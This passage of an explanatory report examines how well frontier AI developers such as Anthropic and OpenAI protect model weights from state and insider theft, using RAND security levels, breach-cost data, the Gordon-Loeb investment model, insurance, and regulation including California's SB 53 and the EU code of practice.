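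EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the rating applies to the companies rather than to particular models. A developer could protect an unreleased model much better than the older ones it sells, and a single rating would not show the difference.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair because SL3 depends on details that outsiders rarely see, such as how many people can access the weights. But an outsider could err in either direction, by missing a good control or by giving credit for one that staff routinely bypass.

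The objection also doesn't affect the main finding, because Anthropic agrees with that finding. Faisal reports that Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its security isn't good enough for models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic describes sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current protections. It also says that no frontier developer meets that standard and that it is investing heavily to do so. Anthropic can't know its rivals' defences in detail, but it has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness.

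CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with Claude's help. The break-in shows that a team far smaller than a crime syndicate can get through some of OpenAI's defences. It doesn't show that OpenAI fails SL3, because getting into a company is a long way from copying its weights.

### What developers have published

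Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published when the company released Claude Opus 4, describes its defences in unusual detail. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own standard and isn't the same as RAND's SL3. The company added more than 100 security controls to meet ASL-3. The table matches some of them to the RAND level that contains the nearest equivalent.

| Anthropic's control | How it works | Nearest RAND level |
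|---|---|---|
| Two-party control | An employee who wants access to weights uses a physical key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval; access then expires | SL3 |
| Decoys | Fake targets raise an alarm when an intruder touches them | SL3 |
| Approved-software list | Company devices refuse to run other programs | SL4 |
| Limits on outbound data | Systems that hold weights can send data out only at a restricted rate | SL4, where hardware must enforce the limit |

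A single SL rating can misrepresent a developer's security, because the developer may have started on SL4 measures while it still has gaps at SL3. RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next, but makes an exception for measures that take years to build.

Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary". It hoped that over time the limits would become strict enough to make it very hard to copy the weights without detection, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems. It also said it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

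Other developers have published aims more often than details. In May 2024 OpenAI called for chips that keep weights encrypted until they reach the processor, and for data centres that can be disconnected from untrusted networks. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers, used fingerprint checks, and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them. These are serious measures, but an outsider can't tell from a list of them how many systems they cover.

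Google DeepMind linked its plans to RAND's scale. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. But these recommendations were for the whole industry, and DeepMind said its own adoption might depend on whether other developers did the same. xAI's framework from the same year aimed only to stop a motivated attacker without state backing.

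### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

Anthropic promised that models under ASL-3 would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees, as well as untargeted attacks by states. It does not cover attacks by states that target Anthropic specifically.

The ASL-3 standard also leaves out "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic added this exclusion in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under the standard, so critics could reasonably suspect that Anthropic narrowed the promise because it couldn't keep it. Anthropic's defence is that it hadn't yet established that the model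 needed ASL-3 and was applying the standard as a precaution.

RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a developer could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. The December rating therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its promise.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking even the narrower promise, because it runs its models in other companies' data centres. The standard covers corporate espionage teams, and a cloud company's own staff can physically reach the machines. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval for access. The accusation largely depends on whether "corporate espionage teams" includes a partner's own employees, which the standard doesn't specify. Habryka is right about the underlying weakness, though, because without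 very good confidential computing, a customer can't protect weights from whoever controls the building and the chips.

The case for excluding states from the standard looks weaker than it did in 2025. Anthropic left them out because it expected tests to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. It was thinking mainly of chemical and biological weapons, which powerful states can already make. But on 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, Faisal reports. Even the most capable state would gain a lot from stealing a model that could make such discoveries. Yet according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's current policy sets thresholds for four dangers, and offensive hacking isn't one of them, so a model's hacking ability doesn't by itself trigger stricter protection.

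Anthropic has also misjudged its own security before. Its February risk report overlooked the platforms where outside contractors rate its models, and the company later raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web. That mistake concerned misuse rather than stolen weights, but it is a good reason for outside checks. Anthropic is easier to criticise partly because it publishes so much. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) credits the company with voluntarily disclosing alarming information.

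### Isolation against speed

Critics think developers could do much more. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between the dangers the companies describe and what they spend on security, and told the Financial Times that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The speaker in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* recalls that Anthropic's security team in 2022 consisted of two people, both part-time. By May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles. That's a large improvement, but it's just above the bottom of the 5–10% range Anthropic had expected to need for a standard that didn't cover targeted attacks by states.

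Developers have three main arguments against going straight to strict isolation. One is that it would slow their research. Even Rosen's recommendations, which include cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting employees' access, would probably do so. Suppose such measures slowed a developer by 10%, so that it lost about five weeks of progress in a year. If it had a six-month lead over a foreign rival and a theft would wipe that out, the measures would protect its lead on balance only if they cut the chance of a theft that year by more than about 20 percentage points. A larger lead or a smaller slowdown would strengthen the case for isolation. This calculation leaves out the harm a state could do with the stolen model, which may matter far more than the lead.

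Developers also argue that their rivals wouldn't wait. If only the most careful developer slowed down, a less careful one might take the lead, and a state could steal that company's model instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) reflects this reasoning. It distinguishes the risk Anthropic's models add, beyond what other developers have already created, from the risk if the whole industry behaved as Anthropic does. It also defends continued development partly by arguing that it keeps Anthropic in a position to do useful things.

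This argument supports common rules, but it is a weaker excuse for poor security at any one company. A thief benefits most from the best model, so the leading developer reduces the danger by protecting its own weights even if no other developer does the same. A leading developer can also slow down without waiting for the others. EconoTimes reported on the day of the Financial Times article that Anthropic had put off its next large training run until at least January 2027, though that doesn't show it would accept a similar delay for security.

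The strongest practical objection is that nobody can seal off a model that serves millions of people, because their requests have to reach the weights and the answers have to come out. RAND accepts this, and even SL5 exempts models in production use from complete isolation, though it calls for more research on how to protect them.

But this doesn't apply to models that only a few hundred people use. A developer could keep an unreleased model on an isolated network and move it to ordinary servers only when it was ready to sell. Staff would find this less convenient, and the released model would still be exposed. A state would get the model later, though, and the developer would have time to learn what the model could do before deciding how widely to run it.

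*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting from American intelligence agencies. RAND expects a developer at SL4 to have staff with this kind of experience and to give its security team the authority to refuse compromises on security when other parts of the company want to move faster. A developer can recruit former intelligence staff within months, but isolated data centres take much longer to build, so it would have to begin construction well before it has a model that needs them.

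## How much should companies spend, and who should pay?

A company should keep adding to its security budget until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. For most companies, this means spending a modest fraction of what they expect to lose. A frontier developer should spend far more than its own losses would justify, because other people would suffer most of the harm from a stolen model. It probably won't unless a law or a large customer requires it.

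### What companies spend

Organisations will spend about $244 billion on information security in 2026, according to *Forecast*, a summary from the research company Gartner (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025). Software Strategies Blog reports a newer Gartner figure of $247.5 billion. Only about 1% of this is for products made specifically to secure AI, a market that Gartner (2026) puts at $2.8 billion in 2026 and forecasts will reach $4.8 billion in 2027.

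The 1% understates what companies spend on protecting AI. It covers software and platforms but not staff, and companies also protect AI with the login checks and monitoring they use for everything else. The definition is also loose, with nearly half of the $2.8 billion in a category called "Other". Gartner sells research to security vendors and their customers, so it benefits from interest in a fast-growing market, but its figures still show that the market is small.

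The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) measures attitudes rather than spending, using a survey of 804 executives, officials and academics in 92 countries in August and September 2025. The share whose organisations check the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37% to 64% in a year. The report says that 87% identified AI vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing risk, but the survey only asked whether each risk had increased, decreased or stayed the same.

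Some of the survey's budget findings rest on very few people. Among chief executives who considered their organisation's defences insufficient, 63% named lack of funds as a main obstacle. All the percentages for that group are consistent with 16 respondents, so the 63% may be ten people. The Forum produced the report with Accenture, which sells security services, and the Forum's cybersecurity centre counts IBM, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks among its partners.

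### What a breach costs

The most widely quoted breach costs come from IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). For this IBM-sponsored research, the Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. It interviewed more than 3,550 security staff and executives, according to Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026). The table combines IBM's figures with others from the same study, taken from a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*.

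| Type of breach | Average cost |
|---|---|
| All breaches | $4.99 million |
| Attacks that used AI | $6 million |
| Attacks that extracted private data from a model | $6.07 million |
| Incidents with AI tools that staff used without approval | $5.39 million |
| All breaches in the United States | $11.5 million |

Detection, investigation and lost business make up about 63% of the average cost of a data breach, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Lost business is hard to measure because a company has to guess how many customers would have stayed. The average cost rose 12% in a year after falling the year before, so it is only about 2% above the 2024 figure of $4.88 million.

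Attacks that used AI cost $1 million more, but AI may not be the reason. Most of them hit critical industries such as finance, where the average breach costs $6.3 million anyway. Victims also can't always tell whether an attacker used AI. Nearly half of the AI attacks they reported were impersonations with faked voices or video, which are very different from the automated break-ins Anthropic describes.

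Baker Donelson reports that 21% of the breaches involved AI systems, up from 13% a year earlier. The most common causes were compromised connections between programs and badly configured cloud accounts, which ordinary security budgets should already cover. The gap between that 21% and the 1% of spending therefore doesn't necessarily mean companies should buy many more AI security products.

IBM sells security software and services, so it gains when companies fear expensive breaches. It also reports that breaches cost almost $2 million less at companies that make extensive use of AI and automation in security, which IBM sells, but those companies may simply be better run. SecureWorld describes IBM's study as the one security teams "quietly use to justify next year's budget", so those teams also benefit from a high estimate of breach costs.

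In a follow-up survey, 85% said they planned to spend more on security after learning what the most advanced AI models can do. Of the original 602 organisations, 456 replied and 356 knew about such models. If the 85% refers to those 356, it represents about 300 organisations, which may not have budgeted for the increase.

Every company in the study had already suffered a breach, which is the study's main limitation for anyone setting a budget. Its findings can give some idea of what a breach might cost, but not of how likely one is.

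### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how a company could combine likelihood and cost to choose a budget. In a simplified version of their model, a company has a probability v of suffering a breach, which would cost it L. If it spends z on extra security, the probability falls to S:

S = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β

The company chooses the z that gives the largest net benefit:

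net benefit = (v − S) × L − z

The numbers α and β describe how much protection a dollar buys. When β is 1, spending 1/α halves the risk, spending 2/α cuts it to a third, and spending 3/α cuts it to a quarter, so each dollar buys less protection than the one before.

Suppose a company has a 30% chance of a breach that would cost $20 million, and spending $1 million would halve the risk. Here v is 0.3, L is $20 million, β is 1 and α is one per million dollars. Without extra security, the expected loss is 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million.

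The first dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by about $6. After the company has spent $1 million, the next dollar reduces it by $1.50. The company should stop when the next dollar would prevent just one dollar of loss. If z is spending in millions of dollars, this happens when 6 ÷ (z + 1)² = 1, which gives z = √6 − 1, or about $1.45 million.

At that point the chance of a breach has fallen from 30% to about 12%, and the expected loss from $6 million to about $2.45 million. After paying for the security, which cost 24% of the original expected loss, the company is about $2.1 million better off. It accepts the remaining risk because reducing it further would cost more than it saves.

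Gordon and Loeb proved that for this formula and one other, the best amount to spend is always below 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. When β is 1, the limit is 25%, so this company is already close to it.

The online retailer can use the same method with smaller numbers. Suppose a breach would cost it $500,000, the risk of one is again 30%, and spending $50,000 would halve that risk. The best budget is then about $37,000. If the retailer instead used IBM's average loss of $4.99 million, the formula would give a budget of about $224,000, six times as much. A small company should therefore estimate its own loss, starting with the sales it would miss and the customers it would have to compensate.

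### Do stronger attackers justify a larger budget?

Suppose attackers improve so that each dollar of security is half as effective, and the company with $20 million at stake has to spend $2 million instead of $1 million to halve its risk. Its best budget hardly changes. The table compares this case with two other ways attackers could improve.

| Situation | Best spend | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
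| Original example | $1.45 million | 12% |
| Each dollar buys half as much protection | $1.46 million | 17% |
| Each dollar buys a quarter as much | $0.90 million | 24% |
| The initial risk doubles to 60% | $2.46 million | 17% |

When security becomes less effective, a company has reason to spend more because more risk remains, but also reason to spend less because each dollar removes less of it. These effects almost cancel out in the second row. In the third, the weaker return matters more, so the best budget falls. If a dollar bought less than a sixth of the original protection, even the first dollar wouldn't pay for itself.

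A larger security budget makes more sense when there are more attackers and the defences still work. AI seems to be making more companies worth attacking, because agents are cheap, but also making some security products less useful, because malware can rebuild itself. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so attackers' use of AI doesn't by itself justify a bigger budget. A security team asking for more money should explain which attacks it expects to stop.

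A company may do better to reduce its possible loss, for example by deleting old customer data so that even stronger attackers can't steal it. In the second row, expected losses and security spending total about $4.9 million. If deleting the data halved the cost of a breach, that total would fall to about $2.9 million, so deletion would be worth doing if it cost less than $2 million.

### Where the model goes wrong

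Gordon and Loeb derived their formulas from economic reasoning "without using any data", according to Colorado State University's *Gordon-Loeb Models*. A company cannot reliably measure α, and its estimate of v may be little more than a guess. If the true initial risk in the example were 15% instead of 30%, the best spend would fall by half, to about $0.73 million.

The 37% limit doesn't always hold either. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that met all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions, but the best level of spending approached 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, it approached 100%. This can happen when a company can remove a threat almost completely and each dollar works nearly as well as the last. If spending $5.9 million would steadily eliminate a $6 million expected loss, the company should spend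 the full $5.9 million.

The model also assumes that a company can buy security in small steps, but some measures, such as building an isolated data centre or hiring a night-time security guard, cannot usefully be done in part. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that large fixed costs weaken their result. The model also covers a single period, although many security measures last for years. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* allows for this and finds that a higher level of protection is worthwhile.

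In the basic model, attackers don't respond to defences. But a thief who finds one shop well protected may try another. The first shop benefits, but some of its spending has only moved the crime. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, extended the model to include this diversion.

The method is still useful because it makes a company state its assumptions and shows how much they matter. But the $1.45 million answer is much less reliable than it looks, and companies shouldn't treat 37% as a spending rule.

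### Why a developer's own calculation falls short

The company in the example counts only its own losses. A frontier developer would lose something if thieves took its model weights, especially if a rival used them to win customers. But if a spy agency secretly used the stolen model to attack other countries' hospitals or banks, the developer might lose very little. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and a company that considers only its profits has no reason to prevent it.

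Suppose a theft would cost the developer $20 million and everyone else $180 million. With the other numbers unchanged, the developer would spend $1.45 million and leave a 12% risk. Counting everyone's losses, the best amount to spend would be about $6.75 million, which would cut the risk to about 4%. The extra $5.3 million would reduce expected losses by about $15 million for everyone else, but by only $1.7 million for the developer.

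These numbers are invented, and the real harm could be far larger. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because a decision-maker shouldn't treat a small chance of catastrophe as equal to a modest certain cost. Their model can explain why a developer will spend too little, but it can't be used to determine how much protection the most dangerous AI models need.

Developers have some reasons to spend more than this calculation suggests. A publicised theft would damage their reputation, and many of their staff care about the danger. But *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), argues that competition pushes them to spend less. The poor security ratings that OpenAI and Anthropic received in December 2026 are consistent with that argument.

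One solution is to tax companies for the risk they create. In a Smith Brain Trust (2022) interview, Lawrence Gordon, co-creator of the Gordon-Loeb model, compared poor security to second-hand smoke and said such a tax makes sense, though the harm to others is hard to work out. The harm from stolen AI model weights would be especially hard to estimate, because there is no known theft of a frontier model. Governments have mostly imposed disclosure and security requirements instead.

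### What insurance can and can't do

Cyber insurance pays some of the costs of an attack, such as investigators, lawyers and lost sales. It suits a company like the retailer, which could survive many small losses but perhaps not a large one. Gordon compares it to fire insurance because applying for a policy makes a company examine its weaknesses.

A company can also lose its policy later if its insurance application was inaccurate. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy because its customer, International Control Services, had said it used multi-factor login to protect its systems but hadn't done so everywhere. The customer agreed to give up the policy. The retailer should check its answers carefully and ask whether a policy covers AI charges that someone fraudulently runs up with a stolen key.

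Attacks by states are harder to insure against. Since March 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. That exclusion might not apply to quietly copying a model, but insurers and customers can spend years arguing over exclusions. The drug company Merck fought its insurers over $1.4 billion in losses from a 2017 attack widely blamed on Russia, and they settled only in 2024.

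Even generous insurance wouldn't solve the developer's incentive problem. Cyber policies usually exclude the lost value of stolen trade secrets. They may cover claims from other people, but only if those people can sue and win. If a court wouldn't hold a developer responsible for what a thief did with its model, the developer's insurer has no reason to charge more for that risk. Insurance can therefore make developers pay for harm to the public only if the law makes them liable for it.

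### Disclosure and security duties

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. A theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer may not have to report a theft by a spy agency if nobody is known to have been hurt.

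The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Adding $1 million to the loss in the worked example raises the best amount to spend only from $1.45 million to $1.51 million. Publishing developers' security promises probably matters more, because customers, journalists and rivals can compare them with what developers do. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by promising little.

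The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories that develop the most capable models to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and criminals, and to put suitable protections in place. They must report a theft of model weights within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. But the AI Act behind it requires adequate security from all developers of the most capable models, whether or not they sign, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The code still lets each developer choose much of its own security target.

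Three major proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would come too late to protect weights stolen during development. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could notice poor security earlier. It would also make developers liable when a model does unintended harm to outsiders, but that rule may not cover harm by a thief who deliberately misuses a stolen copy.

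### What rules achieved in other industries

Mitch and colleagues studied how American rules made companies protect chemical plants, power grids, nuclear reactors, health records, payment cards and government data. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cyber security, then compared four ways to improve security at AI developers.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
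|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Standards for selling AI to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Voluntary work with the government | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are judgements. The researchers had little public data on how secure the regulated companies were, so they couldn't establish which rules worked best. They also spoke to few current employees of AI developers. Open Philanthropy, which supports a lot of work on AI risk, provided part of the funding. The individual cases still contain useful evidence.

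Companies often don't follow the security practices they claim to follow. The Defense Department let its contractors vouch for their own security until auditors checked a sample in 2019 and found missing multi-factor logins and poorly protected information. Health regulators found similar gaps when they began auditing hospitals and insurers. SB 53 and the EU code depend heavily on developers' own descriptions of their security, so they would work better with independent inspections.

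Inspections need money and staff. The office that enforces US health-privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60 for more than a million organisations. The programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies became so slow that some agencies used unapproved services. These problems should be easier to avoid with frontier developers, because there are so few that a team of 60 could examine each one closely.

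Voluntary rules have a mixed record. Electricity companies wrote their own reliability standards, but some didn't follow them, and in 2005 Congress made the standards enforceable. The payment-card industry has done better with its own rules, probably because banks and card networks lose money when a shop leaks card numbers. AI developers don't share losses this way, so certification by an industry body is less promising.

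Strict rules can also do damage. Small defence suppliers complain that security requirements keep them out of the market. Detailed rules can become outdated, as when the government went more than ten years without updating its cyber security guidance for chemical plants. An AI law would do better to name the attackers a developer must be able to stop and let inspectors judge the methods. It should apply only to the few companies whose models would be dangerous if stolen, not to firms like the retailer that only rent a model.

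### Dividing the bill

The government should pay for help that only it can provide, such as intelligence about attackers and official background checks. Mitch and colleagues also suggest that government hackers could test developers' defences.

The case for using public money to pay for developers' guards, secure buildings and extra staff is weaker. Developers profit from their models and should pay to secure them, as nuclear operators do for their plants. A subsidy would also favour the largest companies, which need it least. Subsidies make more sense for a small supplier whose product every developer depends on, or when the government asks for more protection than any company could justify, such as RAND's SL5.

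Developers could also pay for their own inspections. The US nuclear regulator recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it licenses. An AI regulator could charge fees based on how dangerous a developer's models would be if someone stole them.
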